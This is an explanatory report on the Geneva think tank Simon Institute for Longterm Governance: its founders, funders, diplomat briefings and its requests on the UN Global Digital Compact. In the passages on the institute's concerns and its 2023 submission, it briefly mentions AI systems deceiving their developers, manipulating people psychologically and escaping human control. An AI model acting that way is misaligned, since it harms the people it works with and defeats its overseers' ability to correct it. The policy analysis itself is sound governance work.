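# The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and its work on AI governance at the United Nations

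## Who founded the institute, who funds it and how it came to work on AI

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva that works on the international governance of advanced AI, chiefly at the United Nations. Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert founded it in 2021. Its staff train and brief diplomats, connect them with technical researchers, and publish recommendations on how the UN should design its AI bodies. Before focusing on AI, the institute spent its first two years on global catastrophic risks in general, meaning risks of worldwide harm such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. Its earliest projects were on biological threats.

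The institute is named after Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist who won the Turing Award in computing and the Nobel Prize in economics. He is best known for the idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people cannot weigh everything that matters to a decision because their mental capacity is limited. This idea suited the institute because its first aim was to improve how officials make decisions.

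### The founders and their purpose

Stauffer and Seifert (2021), in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, traced the institute back to their student years. They met in 2014 while studying international relations, and a year later they founded Effective Altruism Geneva, a local group of the movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Seifert left university in 2016 to build up the group's projects. According to a profile on the funding site Manifund, Stauffer later studied computational mathematics at Johns Hopkins University and worked at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, which helps academics inform policy debates. Stauffer had also done forecasting research at Geneva's Graduate Institute and advised the European Commission's research centre on using evidence in policy.

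For three years before the launch, the two led a working group inside Effective Altruism Geneva on how policymaking works and how to improve it. They interviewed more than 50 policymakers and researchers and designed the institute around what they heard.

In March 2021, Stauffer and Seifert announced that the institute would work to build concern for future generations into the incentives and decisions of international policymakers. Their reasoning started from longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions made now. They argued that civilisation must survive to flourish in the long run, and that survival requires anticipating and reducing global catastrophic risks. They thought this work should happen in governments and international organisations, which they considered the most influential means people have of coordinating deliberately.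 They listed four things to improve: the stories societies tell about the future, the design of institutions, the policy agenda, and the quality of decision-making. They chose to begin with decision-making because they expected better decisions to make the other three easier.

The founders chose to work with the UN because other longtermist policy organisations worked on national policy in the United States and Britain, with a little in the European Union, which left international bodies neglected. Many of the risks also arise between countries, as with nuclear war, or need a joint response, as with pandemics. They chose Geneva because it hosts a large part of the UN system and almost every government keeps a diplomatic mission there, so they expected work in the city to reach national capitals too. The founders had also lived in Geneva since 2014 and knew people there, and they estimated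 that the city's foundations held $17 billion, most of it out of reach for organisations based elsewhere.

The founders gave themselves until mid-March 2023 to show first signs of impact, and asked a governing board to judge the results. Its members included Ralph Hertwig, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, and Catherine Rhodes, who then ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Seifert told a reader that the board had full power to decide whether the institute continued. Hertwig had described the job as finding out whether the founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases". The institute continued past the deadline and changed its focus that same year.

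### From biological threats to AI

The institute's main project at launch was a tabletop exercise on pandemic preparedness, in which participants act out decisions in an imagined outbreak. Stauffer and Seifert meant it for the diplomats and officials involved in the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and whose member states meet in Geneva. They also planned a network of international civil servants and risk researchers, and a series of working papers on long-term policymaking. The plans did not single out AI, which the launch announcement mentions only once, in a footnote on the fields to which Herbert Simon contributed.

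A year later, in its first annual update in spring 2022, the Simon Institute said it still preferred to work on general risk governance rather than specific threats such as transformative AI and engineered pathogens. It chose the general approach because it suited the way diplomats already talked and kept the institute from looking partisan. Its practical work was still mostly on biological risks. Staff held an event and a dinner alongside meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention and developed the pandemic exercise, though few diplomats could take part because of the time it required and the security clearance many would have needed. The update set out three funding scenarios, and only the most ambitious, at about CHF 8 million, included specialist teams for biosecurity and AI governance.

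The institute shifted its focus to AI in 2023, according to *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile by Digital Watch, a Geneva-based observatory of digital policy. No month is on record, and the institute's projects suggest the shift was gradual. In 2022 and 2023, UN member states were reviewing the Sendai Framework, their agreement on reducing disaster risk, and the institute contributed a study of the risks of emerging technologies that included AI as one case. In January 2023 it ran a workshop on preparing the multilateral system for the future, which covered both biotechnology and AI. A workshop held with the UN Futures Lab Network in September 2023 was still about frontier technologies in general. By 2024 the institute was following the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital technology and AI, draft by draft.

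The institute says it turned to AI because it had come to see it as one of the most consequential technologies of the time. The same wording appears in *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a page on the EA Forum, a discussion forum of the effective altruism movement, so both pages probably draw on the institute's own description of itself. This reason explains why AI deserves attention, but it doesn't explain why the institute gave up the general approach it had defended a year earlier. One plausible explanation is that the first of its two reasons from 2022, that general risk governance suited the UN's conversation, no longer held. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within a year the Secretary-General had appointed an advisory body on AI, which gave AI specialists a UN process to work on.

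The institute now describes its subject as frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Its choice of problems still reflects its original concern. According to Digital Watch, the institute's worries include misinformation and bias, as well as rogue AI systems and a loss of human control.

### Money, staff and leadership

Funding was scarce at first. The institute reported receiving about CHF 144,000 (some $156,000) in its first year. It had asked EA Funds, which distributes donations from the effective altruism movement, for about $600,000 across six proposals and got $46,000. The Swiss government's international law division signed an agreement for CHF 50,000 for a project on the governance of existential risk (risk that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term potential). The Geneva Science-Policy Interface signed one for CHF 30,000 for the pandemic exercise,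 and private donors gave about CHF 68,000. These sums come to roughly CHF 190,000, well above the reported total, possibly because some of the money from the two agreements had not yet arrived.

By the institute's account, EA Funds was cautious because its evaluators worried that a young organisation with public ambitions might do harm through clumsy contact with policymakers, and that an organisation would be harder to assess, and to close, than two individuals. They funded a minimal version to gather evidence. In return, the institute agreed not to seek other grants above CHF 100,000 until March 2022. That spring, Seifert was the only full-time worker, with a salary guaranteed until June. Stauffer worked for the institute for at most 60% of the week and lived on a university salary. The institute also had one contractor.

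Larger grants followed within months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), which runs grant rounds for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had turned down an earlier application but now recommended general support. A panel of evaluators estimates how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant. Software combines the estimates, and Tallinn can adjust the result. The method favours applicants that at least one evaluator is keen on, so a grant does not necessarily mean that the whole panel was convinced. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) list further support for the institute from Tallinn's rounds. In 2025 the whole sum came from evaluators on the main track rather than the two specialised tracks, for fairness and freedom.

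The second large funder of 2022 was the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. An older version of the EA Forum page, last edited in July 2022, records $820,000 as received. Unlike the other large grants, this one has no confirmation from the funder. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and the fund's team resigned the same day. Some researchers never got the money the fund had promised them, and others tried to pay grants back before a court could order it, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). It is unclear whether the Simon Institute spent its grant, kept it or returned some of it.

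The largest grant came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* records the grant. The grant's date comes from a third-party database, Longterm Wiki's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
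| First half of 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $381,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| By July 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $820,000 | EA Forum |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $1,461,194 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Second half of 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $364,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $400,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

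Excluding the FTX money, these grants total about $2.6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures are recommendations, and a few may not be paid. Open Philanthropy's two years of funding would have ended around April 2026, and no renewal has been found.

The timing of the institute's grants gives little support to the idea that it moved to AI for the money. Open Philanthropy's grant came from an AI budget, but it came the year after the institute had narrowed its focus. Tallinn's first grant came while the institute still preferred general risk governance. The hope of AI funding may have played some part, but there is no direct evidence of it. Funders have also described the institute differently. Open Philanthropy's page presents it as a think tank on global catastrophic risks, while Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, mentions only frontier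 AI in its description of the same grant.

The founders, Stauffer and Seifert, still run the Simon Institute. Its list of officers, updated in March 2026, shows them as co-directors with the right to represent the institute but no vote on its committee. The voting members are Naomi Nederlof as president, Adyasha Dash as vice-chair and William Esposito as treasurer, none of whom sat on the board in 2021.

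### The UN's path to AI, and how it negotiates a text

The institute's later work follows a chain of UN decisions that began in the year of its founding:

- **September 2021:** Secretary-General António Guterres publishes *Our Common Agenda*, a report with proposals for renewing international cooperation. They include a Summit of the Future and a Global Digital Compact.
- **October 2023:** Guterres forms the High-level Advisory Body on AI.
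- **September 2024:** The Advisory Body gives its final report. On 22 September, at the Summit of the Future, member states adopt the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. The Compact commits them to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
- **August 2025:** The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, settles the terms of both.
- **February 2026:** The General Assembly appoints the 40 experts of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.
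- **July 2026:** Governments and other participants meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The institute became involved in this process early, for reasons that had little to do with AI. *Our Common Agenda* discussed existential risk and future generations, and the institute counted 17 of the report's 69 proposals as directly relevant to longtermist goals. In 2022 the institute planned its next two years around the Summit, which the UN had scheduled for September 2023 but later postponed by a year.

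Two of the steps, the Compact and the 2025 decision on the panel and the dialogue, were negotiated texts, which usually come about in the same way. The president of the General Assembly picks two ambassadors, normally one from a richer country and one from a poorer country, to lead the talks as co-facilitators. Sweden and Zambia did this for the Compact, and Costa Rica and Spain for the panel and the dialogue. The co-facilitators first hear what governments want, and often take written comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Then they write the first full text, called a zero draft. Delegations ask for additions, cuts and changes of wording, and the co-facilitators respond with a first revision. The cycle repeats until the co-facilitators think everyone can accept the text.

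At that point they may put the text under a "silence procedure", in which it counts as agreed unless a delegation objects by a set deadline. An objection reopens the talks. The General Assembly then adopts the result, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a vote.

A think tank has no vote in these negotiations and is usually outside the room when delegations bargain over wording. It can send comments to the co-facilitators before the zero draft and between revisions, or persuade a delegation to take up its proposal. The drafts are often public, so anyone can see which words changed and when. It is much harder to establish who asked for a change, because several delegations and dozens of organisations may have made the same request.

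## How the institute works with diplomats and researchers

The Simon Institute works mainly as an intermediary between researchers who study global risks and diplomats who negotiate at the UN. Diplomats receive more information than they have time to absorb, and few of them know the specialists who could help them sort it. Researchers often don't know how UN processes work or when an outsider can usefully contribute.

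The two groups also lack a shared vocabulary. In its 2022 update, the Simon Institute reported that talk of existential risk put off officials who wanted to focus on progress, while many found the researchers' proposed solutions too techno-utopian. Some officials asked why they should worry about unlikely disasters when so much already happening looked dangerous. Each part of the UN describes problems in its own terms, such as security, development or human rights, so an argument that works in one forum may fail in another.

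The institute's staff introduce researchers to officials, explain UN processes to the researchers, run workshops for both groups, and train diplomats through briefings and exercises. They hope that diplomats who understand a risk, and know whom to ask about it, will take better-informed positions into negotiations, and that this will lead to better treaties and resolutions, which will then influence what governments do at home. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a diplomat may learn a great deal from a briefing but still have to follow instructions from their government.

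At first the institute avoided making recommendations of its own. In 2022 it said it put forward policy ideas only jointly with subject experts. A badly framed proposal might confuse officials or put off allies, and longtermist organisations broadly agreed that they had few robust ideas for international policy. Bringing people together would build the contacts needed to promote good proposals later.

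By 2024 the institute was writing recommendations on the Global Digital Compact, and in 2025 it did the same for the design of the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, according to Digital Watch. It also began in-depth research on how to design AI institutions, although in 2022 it had planned to build up in-house research only if it found a highly qualified research lead and received more than twice the roughly $4 million it was seeking. Its known grants total less than half of that threshold.

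### Working inside before campaigning in public

The early caution about recommendations reflected Stauffer and Seifert's wider view that a new organisation should earn a place in policy networks before it campaigns in public. Public attention is hard to steer once it builds, and a tiny organisation doesn't have the staff to respond when a campaign goes wrong. A workable proposal also requires detailed knowledge of the institution that will carry it out, which people mostly gain by working with those inside. Some officials already sympathised with the founders' aims but could not raise them because of internal politics or their own careers. An outside organisation could raise them on their behalf.

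The founders had some evidence for this view. Seifert, describing two working papers the institute was preparing, wrote that advocates' connections and knowledge of institutions correlate with their performance, but that a campaign's budget does not correlate with its success. This evidence is fairly weak. Well-connected advocates may pick causes that are already likely to win. The budget finding also came mainly from the United States and may not carry over to the UN, where nearly 200 governments usually look for consensus.

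A reader using the name MichaelA, who leaned towards the founders' approach, objected under the 2021 announcement that public advocacy can create the openings insiders wait for. Campaigning on climate change has probably done so, because politicians know that some people now vote on the issue, and MichaelA thought the civil rights marches had done the same. UN delegates don't face voters, but the governments that instruct them often do. MichaelA also pointed out a middle course, in which an organisation privately recommends specific policies to a small group of officials.

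Seifert replied that public advocacy "doesn't create windows of opportunity, it creates windows of implementation". Under pressure, officials want to be seen doing something, and they often choose whatever looks best at that moment. Pressure therefore helps once someone has a good proposal ready. Seifert made an exception for people who have a single chance to influence the agenda, who might as well try a public campaign and hope that it goes in roughly the right direction. The institute did not see itself in that position, since it expected most of its impact to come 5 to 20 years later. Seifert said it would do some targeted advocacy, but only for general points, such as the neglect of global catastrophic risks.

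The reply is convincing about the content of policies, but less so about how a subject first gets onto the agenda. By the institute's account, *Our Common Agenda* took up the idea of existential risk partly because the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and staff at two other organisations had personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office, and no public campaign was needed. The UN's work on AI, however, gathered pace after ChatGPT had made the technology a public concern. ChatGPT was a product rather than a campaign, but its effect suggests that public attention can open a subject for negotiation before detailed proposals are ready. Working from the inside was a sensible choice for two people with little money, though it meant that the institute had to wait for others to get its subject onto the agenda.

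### What the first year produced

In its first year the institute ran 18 events with 504 attendees, built a database of 270 key contacts, published 14 texts, and accepted 66 people into a network on long-term governance. These figures don't show how many diplomats it reached. Its list of events includes ten talks, most of them for universities and effective altruism groups.

The institute held a two-day online workshop with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of its more substantial events. About 30 people took part, half of them researchers and half officials who worked on risk. Afterwards, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction said it wanted to understand global catastrophic risks better. A sceptical commenter on the 2022 update called such statements "extremely non-committal", which was fair at the time, but the institute and the UN office later wrote a report together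 on hazards that could escalate. The workshop may have helped bring about the report, though nothing on record directly connects the two.

In 2021, the founders set themselves several tests. They expected surveys and case studies to show that policymakers were using the institute's tools and understood catastrophic risks better. The 2022 update included case studies and favourable comments from participants, but no survey of whether policymakers' understanding or practice had changed. The founders also wanted their research to pass peer review. The journal *Complexity* accepted a paper on modelling how policy changes, but two other journals each rejected a paper.

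### The value of one dinner

The institute's clearest estimate of its own impact is for a dinner in November 2021. The biosecurity group of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked the Simon Institute for help before coming to Geneva for a Biological Weapons Convention meeting. Staff arranged several meals, including a dinner with senior figures from important national delegations and international organisations. The dinner cost between $6,000 and $7,000, including staff time. A grantmaker who funded biosecurity work later said they would have paid about $50,000 for it.

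The $50,000 is the amount one grantmaker said they would pay. It depended on how useful they expected the new contacts to be, how much money they had for such projects, and how few alternatives they saw. The grantmaker shared the institute's aims and did not have to pay, and people often name higher sums when a question is hypothetical.

It does not show that any policy changed. To show that, someone would need to know what a delegation thought before the dinner, trace a new position back to a conversation there, and have reason to think the delegation would not have reached the same position anyway. The institute claimed only that the researchers had gained insights and contacts they would otherwise have been unlikely to get, and it described its impact estimates as educated guesses at best.

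Credit for the institute's early work is hard to divide because it did most of that work with partners. The same commenter was unsure of the institute's "Shapley value", a measure that divides a joint result according to what each partner adds. If the dinner was worth $50,000 and could not have happened without both the institute and the Oxford group, each could claim the full $50,000 as the value that would have been lost without it. Together they would then claim twice what the dinner was worth. The Shapley method instead averages what a partner adds over every order in which the partners could have joined. A partner adds nothing if it comes first and $50,000 if it comes second, so each gets $25,000. On these assumptions, the institute's share would still be about four times its costs. The true share is unknown because the Oxford group might have met some of the same people without help.

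The commenter also doubted that the UN mattered much, noting that the United States and Russia negotiated New START, a nuclear arms treaty, outside it, but still thought a grant to the institute made sense as a bet on a small chance of a large success. The institute replied that it appreciated the criticism but had better uses for its time than a detailed response.

### From exercises to training

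Much of the institute's first year did not go to plan. Because of COVID-19, the UN moved several important meetings online, where the institute's long, interactive sessions did not fit the shortened time slots. A two-hour workshop at a UN forum on sustainable development became a talk and a discussion session. Few people came to the institute's only public in-person event, a talk on biological risks.

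Diplomats' lack of time and security clearance had also hindered the three-hour pandemic exercise. The institute concluded that it should go where diplomats already worked and trained, starting with the national missions in Geneva.

The institute's later teaching largely follows that approach. By 2025 it had run a three-part series of AI briefings for the missions in Geneva and courses in English and French for those in New York. Staff also demonstrated AI systems live and gave briefings on narrower subjects, such as how governments might oversee the computing power used to build AI. Other workshops prepared diplomats for the negotiations on the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue. The institute also advises individual officials in private. It may have the most influence there, but outsiders cannot check this.

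Diplomats in Geneva can get similar help elsewhere. The Geneva Internet Platform runs a regular briefing series for the city's missions, and eTrade for all's *Tech attache briefing* (2026) advertised a session in that series on AI governance. The institute's particular strength is probably its focus on the most capable AI systems, but the overlap makes it hard to tell what a delegation learned from the institute and what it would have learned anyway.

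### Channels between the United States and China

The institute has also tried to improve contact between the major powers. *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, a Luma invitation to an event in San Francisco that apparently dates from early 2025, set out its plans. The institute's main aim until September 2025 was a UN scientific panel that both the United States and China would support, but it was also "exploring projects" in US-China mediation. It argued that American diplomacy had become too weak to explain US policy abroad, which was causing misunderstandings with rivals and allies. It thought an independent organisation with contacts in many governments could help fill the gap.

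The GenAI Collective's *Behind the Scenes of Global AI Diplomacy*, an invitation to meet the founders in Washington, went further and described the institute as already "facilitating direct discussions with China". The GenAI Collective is a networking group for people in the AI industry, and its wording may be partly promotional. Neither invitation named any Chinese participants or reported a result. It's reasonable to believe the institute was pursuing such talks, but there is no public evidence of what they achieved.

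The San Francisco invitation also presented diplomacy as a complement to export controls in keeping "authoritarian AI capabilities in check". That may appeal to an American audience, but it is hard to reconcile with the role of a neutral mediator, and Chinese officials could easily read it too. The institute had warned in 2022 that using different framings for different audiences might cause confusion.

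The institute is one of many organisations in this area. The research group Concordia AI has counted 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between experts from China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the US and Chinese governments also resumed official talks after presidents Trump and Xi met in 2026. The American side wanted those talks to focus on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. No public evidence links the institute to the official talks.

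### Advice on the AI summits

Stauffer has also contributed to proposals for AI diplomacy outside the UN. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) makes recommendations for the international meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. Stauffer was one of 21 secondary co-authors out of 30 authors, and the memo states that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. The group included researchers from Chinese institutions and Google DeepMind.

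The memo's central recommendation was that the summits should keep their focus on the most capable AI systems, because no other international forum specialised in them. It proposed two tracks:

- **Track 1** would deal with the governance of advanced AI. A core group of countries would take part, chosen by criteria such as their AI capabilities, with leading AI companies possibly attending as observers.
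- **Track 2** would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI could serve the public interest.

Countries in the core group would bid to host the summit, which would move between regions, and the group would choose each host two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together. A small permanent team would continue the work between annual summits, when officials and technical experts would also meet. The memo also called for regular contact with the UN.

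The argument for a small core group is that it can reach agreements more easily than a meeting of every country, but it leaves most countries out of the discussions on advanced AI. The memo listed 16 possible members for Track 1, including the United States, China, India and the European Union, but no country from Africa or Latin America. This fits poorly with the institute's stated aim of "genuine participation from the Global Majority", meaning the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most people live. Stauffer may not have agreed with this part of the memo.

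Governments have mostly not adopted the proposals. In a July 2026 follow-up, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, this time without Stauffer, found that the summits still had informal rules, agendas set by the host and no lasting secretariat. They again argued for two tracks. Governments had at least announced hosts through 2028, which gives organisers the longer notice recommended in the original memo.

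The next summit will take place in 2027 in Geneva, where the institute is based. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with equal room for the opportunities of AI and its safe use. This agenda is broader than the one the memo proposed for the core track.

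## What the institute asked of the Global Digital Compact

The Simon Institute gave the negotiators of the Global Digital Compact its views on AI at least twice. In early 2023, a year before there was a draft, it sent the UN a submission on large general-purpose AI models. In April 2024, it responded to the zero draft. Member states adopted some of its requests, mostly ones that many others had also made.

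### The 2023 submission

The Simon Institute's *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* grew out of three workshops the institute ran over six months on "future-proofing the UN". AI governance emerged as an important subject for the Compact in these workshops, which included academics, national delegates, companies, international civil servants and civil society groups. Staff then read what other organisations had sent the UN by 31 January 2023 to find something to add. Many had already written about AI regulation in general, so the institute chose foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

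The institute told the UN that developers "grow" these systems more than they design them. A model gains abilities as developers add computing power, but nobody can predict which ones, and even its engineers don't know how it reaches its conclusions. As a result, developers cannot reliably make it act in line with human values.

In its submission, the institute mainly argued that the harms AI already causes and the ones experts fear have the same causes. It listed bias, surveillance, misinformation, privacy violations and inequality as risks of existing models. If developers kept scaling up, AI might also undermine human control over critical infrastructure and manipulate people psychologically. The institute traced these risks to two problems. The first was weak accountability, because a handful of large companies build the models and no single country can easily regulate them. The second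 was a lack of interpretability tools, methods for working out what goes on inside a model. Without them, it is hard to establish who is liable when a model causes harm.

This was a useful argument at the UN, because delegations worried about discrimination and delegations worried about losing control of AI could support the same measures. The argument works better for accountability than for interpretability. Interpretability tools might help an auditor learn why a model rejects certain job applicants, or whether it is deceiving its developers. They would do little about surveillance, where the system usually does what its owner wants, or about inequality, which depends largely on who owns AI and who can afford it.

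The institute made four recommendations:

- The UN should build up expertise on AI. Experts from low- and middle-income countries would get scholarships to visit AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London, and the planned UN Futures Lab would hire people to forecast what AI will be able to do and what harm it might cause.
- Governments should support international coordination among the organisations that audit advanced AI.
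- Governments and companies should share reports of incidents in which AI caused harm, using compatible reporting standards. People who work on advanced AI should have whistleblowing rights.
- Standard-setting bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization should promote safety standards that are compatible across countries without being identical. Governments with different values could then still avoid a race to the bottom.

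The institute also wanted assemblies of ordinary citizens to work alongside UN experts. It stressed that well-aligned AI could greatly help development, which matters to the many UN members whose first concern is economic growth.

### A forum for AI auditors

The institute's model for coordinating auditors was the Regulatory Cooperation Forum of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The forum dates from 2010 and brings together national nuclear regulators, so that countries with long experience of overseeing reactors can help those starting or expanding a nuclear power programme. The IAEA is best known for inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, but the forum has no power to inspect a plant or shut one down.

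AI auditing had a similar imbalance in 2023, with most auditors in the United States and Britain while people all over the world used the models. A forum could have spread auditing skills to other countries and helped auditors agree on methods. The institute thought companies would welcome audits because they were eager to prove themselves trustworthy. That was optimistic, since an audit can also delay a product or reveal something its developer would rather not disclose.

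The comparison is also weaker than it looks. Nuclear regulators are public bodies that can refuse a licence and draw on safety standards the IAEA has developed over decades. AI auditors had no such standards and mostly depended on developers for access to the models. A forum could have helped with the standards, but it could not have forced companies to give auditors access.

### The missing scientific panel

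In its submission, the institute mentioned a UN board of AI experts, which it wanted to supplement with the citizens' assemblies. It called this an "AI Experts Board" in one place and an "AI Ethics Board" in another, and never explained what the board would do. The institute did not propose a scientific panel on AI, although it later spent much of 2025 working on the design of one.

Others were already asking for a panel. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, consulted 41 people from 25 organisations, including DeepMind, Brookings and the OECD. Konrad Seifert took part for the Simon Institute. The participants put forward 224 ideas and then voted on the proposed principles and actions. *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's report on the results, includes a call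 for a UN body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Participants could answer anonymously, so it is impossible to tell whether Seifert suggested or supported the idea.

The consultation also showed that AI specialists were paying little attention to the Compact. Of 34 survey responses, 18 came from people who had not been aware of the process. Some participants said they had too few staff to follow UN negotiations, or could not tell whether a submission would make a difference. The Simon Institute was better placed than most of them because it had already built its work around the UN.

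### The response to the zero draft

The co-facilitators issued the zero draft of the UN's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) on 1 April 2024. They proposed three new mechanisms for AI:

- An international scientific panel would assess risks and opportunities, report every six months and give early warning where necessary.
- An annual global dialogue would bring together experts from companies, universities, civil society and government AI safety institutes.
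- A global fund would pay for data, computing power and training, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025.

The institute wrote a seven-page response, which SebastianSchmidt (2024) summarised on the EA Forum in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. Schmidt called the summary imperfect, and it includes little of the reasoning behind the institute's conclusions. According to Schmidt, the institute praised the draft's ambition and precision, because the co-facilitators had proposed new mechanisms and gone beyond vague principles. It also liked their effort to strengthen existing bodies and avoid overlap, but it named four gaps.

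First, the co-facilitators had treated AI as a single technology. The institute wanted them to distinguish narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from advanced AI. This would help governments balance safety against access. For example, they could put strict rules on the most capable general-purpose models while helping poorer countries obtain a program that detects crop disease. Drawing the line is difficult because the most capable models are often also the most useful, and a country without its own AI industry might suspect that safety rules were a way to keep those models out of its reach.

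Second, the draft contained no red lines, meaning thresholds beyond which the risk from AI would be unacceptable. The proposed panel could have warned governments of a danger, but the governments would not have agreed beforehand on what counted as too dangerous. Agreeing on this is hard because governments would need a way to measure the risk and some idea of how to respond when a developer crossed a red line.

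The third gap was that the co-facilitators had not acknowledged how much the Global South contributes to the AI supply chain. Workers in countries such as Kenya label training data, and African mines supply some of the minerals that electronics need. The draft treated developing countries mainly as needing training, data and computing power. Recognising their contribution would have given them a stronger claim to a share of the benefits and a say in the rules.

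Finally, the institute pointed out that the draft did not specify where or how countries would make decisions about AI. The panel would assess evidence and the dialogue would be for sharing good practice, but neither could make decisions. The co-facilitators may have left this open on purpose, since proposing a body with real authority could have lost them the agreement of several powerful states.

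The four gaps do not include auditing or incident sharing, although the institute had asked for both a year earlier and the zero draft provided for neither. The institute may have dropped them because it thought the larger questions mattered more, or Schmidt may have left them out. Digital Watch reports that the institute responded to several versions of the text during 2024, but there is no known public account of its comments on the later ones.

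### What member states adopted

States nearly failed to agree on the Compact. More than ten broke the silence procedure before the Summit of the Future, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). As the Summit opened, Russia and other states, including Iran, North Korea and Syria, proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future, to which the Compact was annexed. They wanted to rule out intervention in matters of national sovereignty and put talks between governments first, which would have reduced the role of civil society and companies. UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reported that the General Assembly decided not to act on the amendment. The Assembly adopted the Pact and the Compact by consensus.

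In the final text of the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, member states kept the panel and the dialogue but removed much of the detail, including the six-monthly reports and the early warnings. They placed the dialogue inside the UN and opened it to governments generally, rather than having AI safety institutes and similar offices represent them, as the co-facilitators had first proposed. In place of the $100 million fund, they asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing. Money was a major issue throughout the talks, according to Narayanan's South Centre policy brief, *Global Digital Compact* (2025).

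Member states also acknowledged that some risks of new technologies are not yet fully known. They committed themselves to promoting transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI, as the list of commitments in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* shows. These commitments come close to the institute's general principles from 2023. Its specific requests did less well:

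| Request | Year | Zero draft | Adopted Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| More AI expertise for the UN and poorer countries | 2023 | Partly present | Partly present |
| International coordination of AI auditors | 2023 | Absent | Absent |
| Sharing of AI incidents | 2023 | Absent | Absent |
| Interoperable safety standards | 2023 | Present | Present |
| Distinction between narrow and advanced AI | 2024 | Absent | Absent |
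| Red lines | 2024 | Absent | Absent |
| Recognition of the Global South's part in the supply chain | 2024 | Absent | Absent |
| Clarity on where countries will make decisions | 2024 | Absent | Partly present |

Whether the requests on expertise and decisions were met is a matter of judgement. Both texts support training in developing countries and a panel of experts, but neither contains the scholarships, forecasters or citizens' assemblies that the institute had suggested. The adopted Compact gives governments a place at the UN to discuss AI governance, but the dialogue has no power to make rules.

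### Why a match does not prove influence

Schmidt noted that hundreds of others, from China and Microsoft to private individuals, sent in contributions on the Compact. The UN's web page for the *Global Digital Compact* lists four online sessions for outside groups between April and August 2024. When so many people ask for similar things, the final text will match many of their requests, including those of organisations that no negotiator listened to.

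Interoperable standards are the clearest match in the table, but participants in the Future of Life Institute's consultation had also asked for AI frameworks to be as interoperable as possible. Governments had their own reasons for wanting the discussion at the UN. China, for example, called the UN the most suitable forum at a consultation in February 2024, according to an AI-generated record in Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders (2024)* (2024). Pressure from a large state is more likely to have caused the changes to the dialogue than a small think tank's complaint about decision-making.

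At the same consultation, Brazil backed an international scientific body that would build consensus on digital technology, including AI. The panel is probably the Compact's most important result on AI, and it was in the zero draft before the institute sent its response.

A match would be stronger evidence if the institute had asked for something unusual and the text had then included it. Its most distinctive request was the forum for auditors, which neither text contains. The Luma invitation to the institute's San Francisco event praised the institute's "neutral facilitation" of processes such as the Compact. Sweden and Zambia facilitated the negotiation, so the phrase presumably refers to the institute's workshops and briefings.

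### The Advisory Body

The Secretary-General's Advisory Body is a more likely source for the Compact's AI section. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (Kaye, 2024) notes that they published their interim report on 21 December 2023, two months after the body was formed.

That report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), set out what international AI governance should do before settling which institutions should do it. According to eTrade for all's *Governing AI for Humanity*, the tasks included regularly assessing the state of AI, harmonising standards and safety frameworks, and monitoring risks. Just over three months later, the Compact's zero draft proposed a panel for the first task and called on standard-setting bodies for the second. Project DISCO, a technology industry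 blog, had expected the Advisory Body to influence the Compact's AI section. The overlap and timing make this plausible but don't prove that the co-facilitators took the ideas from the report.

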